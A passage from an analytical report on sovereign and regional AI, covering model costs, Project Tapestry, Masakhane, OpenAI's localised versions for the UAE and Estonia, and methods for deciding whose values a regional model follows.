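The lower figure is probably the better guide for a consortium, because consortia usually aim for levels of performance that the leading companies passed some time ago. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a company first reaches a given level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even so, a government that approved a model because it would be cheaper than a foreign service could find that the foreign service was cheaper by the time the model was ready.

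These estimates cover the price of using a model, and the cost of training one may not fall at the same rate. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. Some companies may be selling answers at a loss, and a low price for physics questions in English is weak evidence of the price of good answers in Lao.

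Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the leaders' models are rapidly becoming cheaper as well as better. Regional developers face the same competition with fewer resources. But a region that adapts an open-weight base can benefit from other developers' progress by collecting its text and recruiting its team first, then choosing the newest base just before training. With 1,000 chips, continued pretraining in the example above would take less than four days. A team training a very large model from scratch has to settle the design much earlier, as BigScience did.

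A model's age also matters less if its main purpose is to avoid being cut off. A two-year-old model on a ministry's own machines would have kept working in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable. Its sponsors would have to accept that it was a reserve and that most people would prefer a newer model.

In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. The World Economic Forum similarly recommends that countries decide, for each layer of AI technology, what to build at home and what to share with trusted partners.

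### Project Tapestry: a shared base with national versions

Project Tapestry is an attempt to train one base model across many countries without collecting their data in one place. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026. Its chief science adviser is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award.

According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, each participating site receives a copy of the base and trains it further on local data. The site can then send back the resulting changes to the weights. A central team reviews these changes, combines them and distributes an improved base, and the cycle repeats. In its simplest form, the combination is

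θ_new = θ_old + a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + aₖΔₖ,

where Δ₁ is the change from the first site's training and a₁ is how much influence the consortium gives it.

Partners can publish their data, let the consortium train on it but not share it, keep it on their own computers and share only the changes to the weights, or use it only for their own version of the model. Each partner can also do its own post-training, so Vietnam and India could start from the same base model but write different rules about religion or politics.

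This design addresses a weakness in SEA-LION and Latam-GPT, whose foreign suppliers could stop publishing new models. Christopher Nguyen, Tapestry's chief architect, calls his aim "anti-capture", meaning that no organisation should be able to withdraw the shared work after others have come to rely on it. Tapestry may have the same weakness at first, though. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site, one working group is responsible for choosing an initial open-weight base and planning the move to a consortium-owned one when there is enough computing power and data.

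The commitments so far are mostly of people and expertise. BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian project based around the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, agreed in June 2026 to anchor India's part and help lead the work on distributed training. The AI Alliance announced no sum of money or number of chips. BharatGen does bring experience. It has trained a model called Param-1, with 2.9 billion parameters, on 7.5 trillion tokens, over a third of them Indian, according to India's Department of Science and Technology. By the rule above, that took about

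6 × 2.9 billion × 7.5 trillion / (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 91,000 GPU-hours,

slightly more than the continued-pretraining example.

Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the technology company FPT are also involved, and Australia's Monash University has run one of the training sites. Common Crawl has promised expertise in web data and multilingual coverage. Researchers from AI Singapore, MBZUAI and the Swiss Apertus project attended the founding workshop in Paris, but their attendance does not commit their institutions to anything. The workshop's organisers were still looking for funding and working out the project's governance and legal structure.

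The project had its first technical results on 1 September. Four sites, in India, Australia and the United States, trained shared models while keeping their training data where it was, as the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page reports. Local training continued when another site lost its connection. The other findings were less encouraging:

- When the sites combined their weights half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse.
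- The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one. It finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates.

Both problems would matter more with larger models. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, so sending them once over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 19 minutes. Sending the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model takes almost two hours. Frequent exchanges therefore need fast networks, and a poorer country with slow networks could contribute little to the model it helped to start.

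The most important result comes from Tapestry's researchers, who found that continuing a model's pretraining on culturally grounded text changed its answers to values surveys but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The experiment appears to have used a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, so a larger one might behave differently. Still, the result weakens the AI Alliance's statement in June that Tapestry had already made progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. It also suggests that a country could train a base model on its own literature and newspapers and still get a foreign-sounding assistant, unless it also did its own post-training.

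Keeping the data at home leaves some questions of control open. Changes to the weights can sometimes reveal parts of the training data, and Tapestry has assigned a working group to study such leaks. The central team also has to decide which changes to accept and how much each should count. If two countries train on opposing accounts of a border dispute, deciding how much each country's changes count is partly a political choice.

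The AI Alliance plans to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and a very large one no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find the computing, data and money. There is no clear sign yet of the small model. So far, Tapestry has shown that institutions in different countries can train a model together over a network, but not that the resulting model can match one trained in one place.

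### Masakhane: pooling data and people

Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, has pooled work on African languages since 2019 without trying to build one large model. It began as a network of volunteer researchers, many without formal training in the field. By 2020 they had produced translation tests for more than 30 African languages. They later built datasets for recognising names of people and places, classifying news, answering questions and detecting sentiment, usually with native speakers checking the text.

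In 2022 Masakhane researchers tested how well a model could find names in one language after training on another. Training on the best source language, often a related African one, gave scores 14 points higher on average than training on English. A Ghanaian team's data can therefore improve a Nigerian team's model. In another project, they found that a few thousand good translations were enough to improve an existing translation model substantially.

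For these languages, a lack of text limits training much more than a lack of chips. In 2024 the South African company Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model for five African languages, on 2.4 billion tokens. By the same rule, one pass over that text takes about four GPU-hours, or $12 at current rental prices. The real run was surely less efficient, but even a hundred times that price would be trivial, and more computing could not have supplied the missing Hausa and isiXhosa text.

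Most of the money has come from foundations and technology companies outside Africa. The Lacuna Fund paid for several collections. Its backers include the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charitable arm, which also gave Masakhane $3 million in 2025. A related project, African Next Voices, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. If the grant covered the whole cost, each hour cost about $240. These amounts are small by AI standards, but Masakhane depends on foreign donors much as SEA-LION depends on foreign base models.

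For many African languages, religious translations were by far the largest source of text. Masakhane's early translation work relied heavily on JW300, a collection of texts that researchers had copied from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. The site's terms did not allow copying, and the Jehovah's Witnesses refused permission when asked, so Masakhane's volunteers had to find other text.

Under an open licence, a foreign company can use recordings of Kenyan speakers in a paid product and owe the speakers nothing. Lawyers at the University of Pretoria have drafted the Nwulite Obodo licence to address this. It lets people in Africa and other developing countries use data on generous terms, but requires users elsewhere to share some of the benefits with the community that supplied it. The licence is fairer to the speakers, but it makes data harder to combine with ordinary open collections, and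 it would be difficult to enforce against a company that keeps its training data secret. The Human Genome Project, by contrast, let anyone use its data, including its rival Celera.

Shared data have clear advantages over a shared model. Each group can work on its own language without waiting for the others, and the results can go into every new base model. But shared data give a country less control. A government that has contributed excellent Yoruba text still has no model to run if a foreign company withdraws access, and the companies with the best models may gain most from the text. Tests of names and news topics also do not show what opinions a model will express.

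A pool of example answers would address that last gap. If local writers were paid $4 per example, matching EuroLLM's average of 62,000 examples per language would cost about $250,000 per language, close to the cost of renting chips for continued pretraining. Each country could write its own answers on contested subjects, share answers on uncontroversial ones, and reuse the whole set when a better base model came out.

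## Localised ChatGPT for the UAE and Estonia

A government can ask a foreign company to adapt a model instead of building its own. OpenAI has offered this since May 2025 through its OpenAI for Countries programme, and the United Arab Emirates was the first partner. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promises to help governments build sovereign AI "in coordination with the U.S. government". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, described the division of labour that month: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, 2025).

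Some of OpenAI's partners already fund their own models. The UAE has Jais and Falcon. Singapore funds SEA-LION, but in May 2026 it joined OpenAI's education programme, partly to help pupils learn their mother tongues, according to OpenAI (2026). The mother tongues taught in Singapore's schools include Malay and Tamil, which SEA-LION also covers.

### Versions for officials, the public and students

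*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor on 6 February 2026, reported that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE with G42, the Abu Dhabi group behind Jais. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. It would speak the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

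That claim comes from one unnamed source describing what the customer wanted, and it does not show that OpenAI agreed. It is still plausible, because G42 is close to the ruling family. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

The public in the UAE would still get the global ChatGPT. Albergotti reports that OpenAI planned to change ChatGPT's answers only where Emirati law prohibits content, and to tell users when it did so. In Estonia, OpenAI has helped make a different product, a learning app for upper secondary schools.

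| | UAE government version | Estonian school app |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Not public | Education ministry and private partners, half each |
| Who owns the weights | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Starting point | ChatGPT | ChatGPT Edu, the version for education |
| Who shapes its behaviour | OpenAI and G42 | Education ministry, Estonian researchers and OpenAI |
| Who can change it | OpenAI; the government's powers are not public | The Estonian team through instructions, OpenAI in all other ways |

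OpenAI adapts a finished model to each country through post-training, because retraining the whole model each time would cost too much. For a dialect, post-training mostly teaches the model to make better use of examples it saw in pretraining. Training on political examples is riskier. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with small models, training on one set of political questions also shifted answers on subjects outside the set.

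### What Estonia changed

Between 64 and 90 per cent of Estonian students were already using tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, often to get a finished answer quickly. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a new app, run by the national programme of the same name, that responds differently. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time.

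Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes and reassuring them that confusion is part of learning. The team keeps testing the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it fails to meet them. Outside language lessons, the app replies only in Estonian.

The programme's head, Ivo Visak, also wants OpenAI and Google to adapt their protections for under-18s to Estonia, so that a student in trouble is directed to Estonian youth services and the local emergency number, 112, rather than told to call 911. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that a new law treats students' chats as private correspondence, so teachers cannot read them without consent. The contracts with OpenAI and Google bar both companies from training models on student data, according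 to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*.

These changes put Estonian ideas about teaching into the app. Estonia and OpenAI both want students to learn, so the changes show little about what happens when a government and OpenAI disagree about politics.

The pilot year had a budget of €4 million for about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, or

4,000,000 / 24,900 ≈ €160 per person.

The programme also includes teacher training and research, so this is cheap. It was also fairly quick. Estonia agreed the partnership in February 2025, and students had the app by late January 2026. Part of the wait was for a change in the law, since schools had no legal basis for using AI in formal lessons until December 2025.

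Before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that the developers had found students unwilling to use the app. About 900 students who tried an early version were more positive and liked being asked questions. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five of those eligible. Fintech Baltic reports that in May the education minister said about half of the 20,000 eligible students were using it. The same month, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, which seems to count everyone with access.

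Estonia is extending the programme to more general and vocational schools in the 2026/27 school year, according to Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching*.

### Which promises cover a government's own version

OpenAI published its localisation policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as Semafor's report. The policy begins with red lines that apply wherever people use OpenAI's models. OpenAI will not let the models enable violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or be used for large-scale manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It also commits to protecting users' privacy.

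OpenAI also promises that localisation in the products it offers directly to consumers will not change "the substance or balance of facts presented", though it may change the language or tone of an answer. It says that when a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT will also label anything added.

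OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, encourages outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow its consumer principles but does not require it. The principles would almost certainly be optional for a chatbot for Emirati officials. They are probably optional for Estonia's app too, since it runs on ChatGPT Edu, although OpenAI uses the app as an example in its localisation policy.

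| Promise | Public ChatGPT | UAE government version | Estonian school app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Localisation does not change the facts or their balance | Yes, unless the law requires it | Optional | Probably optional |
| Users see when the law has removed something | Yes | Optional | Probably optional |

The gap matters because of how OpenAI ranks instructions. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system instructions, those of the developer who builds a service, and those of the user. Guidelines come last, and the context of a conversation can override them. Objectivity is a user-level default, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an explicit instruction can override it.

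Suppose a ministry tells its assistant to give the government's account of a border dispute, and an official then asks for a neutral one. The ministry is the developer, so its instruction outranks the official's. Unless the answer breaks a higher rule, the official gets the government's account, and OpenAI does not require the ministry to disclose what that account leaves out.

OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to be "less competitive in an open market". This argument is reasonable for a shop's chatbot, since customers can go elsewhere, but officials have to use the assistant their ministry chooses, and people who need a permit cannot apply to another government instead.

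Officials could open the public ChatGPT and compare answers, if their employer allows it. But the only firm limits on the official version would be the red lines and the Model Spec's root and system rules, which developers cannot override. The root rules mostly forbid serious harm and breaking the law. A chatbot would clearly violate these limits by helping to persecute dissidents, but probably not by repeating government policy to civil servants. To enforce them, OpenAI would have to notice the misuse and act against an important partner. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025.

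The public version also has a loophole. Under the Model Spec, localisation cannot override the binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance", so a government could change what ChatGPT tells the public by passing a law. The notices would make this much better than silent censorship, because people would at least know there was something to look for elsewhere.

Notices work best when a whole subject is missing. They are less useful when only the emphasis changes, such as when an answer gives a government's critics one sentence instead of three. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts rules out such changes in its consumer products, but outsiders could detect them only by comparing many answers.

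### What has happened since February

There is no clear sign that the UAE government's version has launched. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. The official account (Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, 2026) mentions neither a locally tuned ChatGPT nor political content. An Abu Dhabi official later said the partnership had begun early in the year (Essaid, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026). That timing fits Semafor's report, but the official may have meant a separate project.

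One of the agreements covers a system that helps officials check applications for permits and certificates. The government has converted some of its regulations into machine-readable form, and OpenAI's models compare each application with them. The first pilot covers food imports. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it and make the final decision themselves.

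This kind of localisation is much easier to check than a political outlook, because the government has written its rules down and officials can see whether the model has applied them correctly. Applicants would also benefit if the government showed them the same information.

Another of the agreements makes Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, OpenAI's partner for five years in bringing its models to Emirati government, businesses and schools. G42 will therefore promote OpenAI's models alongside its own Jais. In July, Inception42 made a similar deal with Microsoft to support a national drive to use AI agents in half of government operations within two years (Zaman, *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations*, 2026).

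OpenAI's education programme has also grown. Its first members included Estonia, the UAE, Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan and Jordan. OpenAI reports that over a million students in Jordan have "engaged" with Siraj, an AI teaching assistant, and that 44,000 teachers in Kazakhstan sent 1.5 million prompts in their first month, or about 34 each. The Jordanian figure may include students who tried Siraj only once, but the numbers still suggest a reach that few of the regional models can show.

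Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how localisation affects ChatGPT's political answers. Researchers could start with the public version by asking the same questions in the UAE and in a country with fewer restrictions, in Arabic and English. They cannot do this with a chatbot that only officials can use. In March OpenAI released a set of tests for how well its models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI could run them on each localised version and publish the results, though it would be checking its own work.

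The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of the Estonian school app. The trial measures learning and motivation, so it will not fill this gap. Its results were due in late 2026.

The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has also analysed the programme's risks. It identified 12, including harm to the Estonian language and culture, weak data protection and unreliable technology, according to *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. AI Leap calls the analysis independent, but it commissioned the work, and other researchers at the same university helped to develop the app. Estonians can still read and dispute the analysis, whereas the UAE has published nothing similar about its government's version of ChatGPT.

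### What a government gains and gives up

The strongest argument for localisation is that it gives people a capable assistant quickly. Estonia put an adapted model into schools in about a year, while OpenEuroLLM had only small trial models after 13 months. Estonia looked for a European supplier first. Riin Saadjärv of the education ministry told The Innovator that it had negotiated with Mistral, a French company, but that Mistral's product was not ready.

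In return, a government accepts a supplier that can change the model or stop providing it. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi firm named OpenAI partner* reports that OpenAI has let business customers in the UAE store their data there since November 2025 and run its models there since August 2026. This gives the UAE more control over its data, but nothing in the published terms lets it keep the weights if OpenAI leaves or the US government orders OpenAI to stop providing the model. After the American order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable, losing the model this way is a realistic risk.

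Kiril Evtimov, G42's technology chief, seemed to accept such limits in 2025. He suggested that countries use open models for some government services and added, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get."

OpenAI also controls the rules in its Model Spec. It says that any employee can propose changes, staff from several departments approve them, and the company considers public feedback. Foreign governments can lobby the company, but they have no vote. The UAE has more influence than most because it hosts a large data centre for OpenAI and is investing in the company's infrastructure in the United States. Estonia, whose language has only about a million speakers, has much less to offer.

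Private negotiation is a weak way to decide a chatbot's values, even if both sides keep their promises. A company and a government can agree on what the chatbot should say about the monarchy without asking anyone who lives under it, and it is disputed whether the government may speak for those people. Estonia's arrangement is more open. Parliament had to change the law before students could use the app, and the public knows roughly who wrote the criteria for its behaviour.

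Estonia can also use the same 19 criteria to test another supplier's model, though the team would have to redo much of the tuning. It already gives teachers access to Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT, and Saadjärv says the ministry will negotiate with any European company whose model meets its requirements.

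## Disputes over whose values a regional model should follow

Describing a good tutor, which Estonia did in 19 criteria, is much easier than writing down what a country, let alone a region, wants a chatbot to say about marriage, religion or the state. For that, a developer needs a value specification, which sets out the values a model should follow, who chose them and how to settle conflicts between them. Developers have drawn these values from law and state policy, written charters, opinion surveys, public deliberation and the preferences of paid raters.

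### Law and state policy

A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 turned the state's demand that models uphold "core socialist values" into unusually exact rules. Developers had to prepare at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones, so a developer could not comply by making it avoid Chinese politics altogether.

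The case for using law, such as the EU's AI Act, is that it is public, has democratic authority and binds every company equally. But law is a much weaker guide to public opinion where the government's critics cannot publish freely or stand for election. Foreigners also have no say in a country's laws, which matters for a regional model. For example, a Filipino who uses a model built on a Chinese base may get answers shaped by Chinese rules.

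Where no law applies, developers may rely on their own interpretation of state policy, as the Jais team did when it rewarded answers that confirm a country's narrative.

### A written charter

The Swiss AI Charter, which guided the post-training of Apertus, fills a little over two pages. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers wrote 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses, on subjects such as respectful communication, preventing harm and keeping humans in control. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to score answers against the charter, prompting it to give a mark from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining. The interpretation of the Swiss principles in each case therefore depended on a Chinese model.

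The developers also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. They report average agreement of 97.3 per cent, but this excludes "neutral" answers. Including them lowers the figure to about 91 per cent. That is still very high, though few people would object to an article requiring clear, accurate and useful answers. Respondents ranked the articles on collective decision-making and on resolving value conflicts among the least important, yet these matter most when people disagree. Respondents could approve or reject the articles but not rewrite them, although the team plans to open the charter to wider revision.

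In *Stronger Together* (2023), Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues warn that AI charters meant to be universal often end up vague or ineffective. They compare modern versions of the Hippocratic Oath. The Italian version has doctors promise never to perform acts aimed at causing death, which rules out euthanasia, while the American version has no such promise. A charter for several countries would have to leave such subjects out or give each country its own clause.

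A charter's main advantage is still its openness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the choices of individual raters.

### Opinion surveys and the case of LKValues

Surveys can include people who would never be invited to draft a charter. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, used one to produce training data for Sri Lanka, which has no official list of national values. They worked in five steps:

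1. They collected 51 candidate values from international questionnaires, including the World Values Survey, and from the suggestions of seven chatbots.
2. They put 41 questions online in Sinhala, Tamil and English for 30 days. They hoped for 385 respondents and got 205.
3. They kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed.
4. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini match 46,717 news articles to these values and turn them into about 150,000 examples. Each describes a situation, names a value and explains how the situation supports it.
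5. They translated the English examples into Sinhala with Google Translate.

Some of the survey results are hard to believe. Only 10.7 per cent of respondents endorsed democracy, 7.9 per cent anti-corruption and 31.6 per cent peace, so the team dropped all three. Yet in 2022 mass protests, partly over corruption, forced Sri Lanka's president to flee the country. Muthugala and colleagues attribute some of the low scores to wording. Many respondents rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it more strongly when the question described a situation.

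The cut-off of 50 per cent also gave small differences too much weight. Equality passed with 52.5 per cent of 202 answers. At the 85 per cent confidence level that the team used, the margin of error is

1.44 × √(0.525 × 0.475 / 202) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percentage points, so true support could easily be below half. At the more usual 95 per cent level the margin is about 7 points. Neither figure allows for the fact that the respondents were volunteers and not a random sample.

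The developers did not follow the results strictly either, and kept eight of the 11 rejected values, including peace and political freedom, in the keyword list they used to produce the training examples. This probably improved the data, but it means the developers, not the respondents, made the final choice of values.

Minorities had little influence. Of the 205 respondents, 162 were Sinhalese and only three were Burghers, a small community partly descended from European colonists. Even a perfect sample would not have solved the problem, because the majority rule favours the largest group. Sinhalese people make up about three-quarters of the population. Suppose 70 per cent of them endorse a value and nobody else does. Total support is

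0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5 per cent,

and the value stays. Now suppose that everyone in the minorities endorses a different value, along with 30 per cent of Sinhalese people. Support is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 47.5 per cent,

and the value goes. A minority that usually disagrees with the majority can lose in this way on one value after another.

The training examples made this imbalance worse. The instructions given to GPT-5-Mini described Sri Lankan values as a blend of Buddhist ethics, constitutional principles and cultural norms, although about 30 per cent of the population is Hindu, Muslim or Christian. None of the examples is in Tamil. Because every example shows a situation supporting a value, the model never learns to weigh one value against another. One example presents a university that brings in the police to deal with a student siege as upholding authority, and the explanation leaves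 out what the students wanted. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge the lack of Tamil and of conflicting values, and plan to add Tamil.

Training on the examples had mixed results on the team's own test of value judgements. The score of a 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model rose from 61.0 to 86.3 per cent, partly because it stopped giving answers in an invalid format. A Cohere model's score fell from 73.4 to 56.9 per cent. Google's Gemma 4 scored 95.3 per cent without this training, which suggests that the test mostly covers values that Sri Lankans share with many other people.

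A survey is still one of the easiest methods to check and repeat. The team published its support figures for each value, so critics can see where the cut-off mattered. A government could repeat the survey with several thousand randomly chosen people, extra respondents from small groups and better questions.

### Public deliberation

Deliberation lets people propose principles as well as judge them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, but do not reply to each other directly. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and unclear, offensive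 or irrelevant statements.

The researchers wanted to avoid a tyranny of the majority. Software sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and in this case found two. It then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2).

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. If group 1 contains two-thirds of the participants, a statement with 98 per cent support there and 70 per cent in group 2 has about 89 per cent support overall, but its GAC score is only 0.69. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included, even though it has less support overall.

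The cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, because the team set it so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. It would not suit a region with many groups, because the score multiplies the groups' levels of support and so falls as groups are added. If five groups each support a statement at 90 per cent, it scores 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The software also identifies groups only by their votes, so a small religious minority that mostly votes like everyone else has no group of its own.

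*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection by letting a group block a statement it dislikes, but the group still cannot get its own priorities adopted unless the other group agrees.

About half the ideas in the public's list of principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on the needs of disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than the other in all nine areas tested and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. But the researchers had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and they set no rule for which principle should prevail when two conflicted.

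OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI consulted the public but decided itself which changes to adopt, and it did not check the final proposals with participants.

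### The preferences of paid raters

For preference optimisation, developers often pay people to choose between a model's answers. The advantage is that raters react to actual answers instead of abstract principles. But they can only choose from the answers they are shown. If every answer to a grieving person is secular, a rater who would prefer religious comfort can't express that preference.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. In most cases the answers differed along one of two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional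 and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

People within each country disagreed widely, but the overall pattern was much the same in all five countries. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and they matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

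This is good evidence that a single national setting will not suit everyone in a country, but it does not show that French and Indian people agree about religion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike because the requests were mostly non-political, whereas the World Values Survey includes questions about God, abortion and homosexuality.

The researchers also found a simple way to give raters more varied answers to choose from. When they sampled four answers separately, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional one, on average. Asking a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

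The paid raters were less representative than the people in the survey. All needed some English, and many people over 55 had trouble with the software. In India, 69 per cent of the raters were men, only 4 per cent were over 55 and about 82 per cent had completed higher education. The prepared questions avoided politics and human rights, though raters could bring them up. But the dataset keeps each person's choices separate, so developers can give more weight to under-represented groups or study disagreements that an average would hide.

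### How the counting rule can decide the answer

Even with perfect data, a regional project has to decide how to combine the views of different countries. Suppose three countries share a model, and people in each answer a survey on whether they endorse a statement.

| Country | Population | Endorse the statement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | 30% |
| B | 30 million | 60% |
| C | 10 million | 90% |

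If every person counts equally, support is

0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 45 per cent,

and the model rejects the statement. If every country counts equally, support is

(30 + 60 + 90) / 3 = 60 per cent,

and the model endorses it. Treating the countries as groups in Anthropic's formula gives 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.16, far too low to adopt the statement as a principle. If each country has its own answer, the results are no, yes and yes. Nobody's opinion changes in any of these calculations, so whoever chooses the rule also chooses the answer.

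Giving each country its own answer contradicts fewer people than giving the whole region one answer, but it still contradicts 31 million: 18 million in country A, 12 million in B and 1 million in C. A regional "no" contradicts the 45 million people who endorse the statement, and a regional "yes" contradicts the other 55 million. Tailoring answers to each person would contradict almost no one, but people would then hear only what they already believed.

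Averages can also hide problems after a model is released. *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on profiles of 1,396 people from 74 countries and regions. The best model followed people's stated preferences 79 per cent of the time overall, but results varied a lot between countries and social groups. Most of these preferences concerned qualities such as creativity and accuracy, and disagreement over moral questions could well be wider.

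Negotiation is an alternative to counting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained model "agents" on World Values Survey answers from eight countries and had pairs of them negotiate. Each agent tried to maximise

U = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty.

Consistency measures how close a proposal is to the agent's original position, acceptance measures how close it is to the other side's, and novelty measures how little it repeats earlier proposals. The talks ended when neither agent could do better by changing its proposals. In ordinary debates between the American and Thai agents, the outcome moved towards the American position, while negotiated outcomes were about equally far from both positions.

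This could help developers draft compromises, but nobody in Thailand or the United States agreed to the results. Each country had only one agent, so minorities had no separate representation. A midpoint can also be unjust, as it would be between persecuting a group and leaving it alone.

### Local values and universal rights

The argument for local control starts from self-determination. For generations, colonial governments decided which laws and schoolbooks were suitable for other people's countries. Indonesians have a similar complaint when a company in California decides what a chatbot may say about family life in Jakarta, since they cannot vote the company out. Foreign assumptions can also make advice worse, as when a model treats living with one's parents at 30 as a failure in places where most people consider it normal.

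Opponents reply that some rights belong to everyone, and that governments tend to define local values in ways that suit themselves. Asian politicians and intellectuals had much the same argument in the 1990s. In 1991 Singapore adopted five official "Shared Values", including "nation before community and society above self" and "consensus, not conflict". In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian governments accepted that human rights were universal but said that any account of them had to consider national and regional differences. In 1994 Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, argued that Eastern societies sought order first, so that everyone could enjoy their freedoms. Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister, also defended Asian values against Western criticism.

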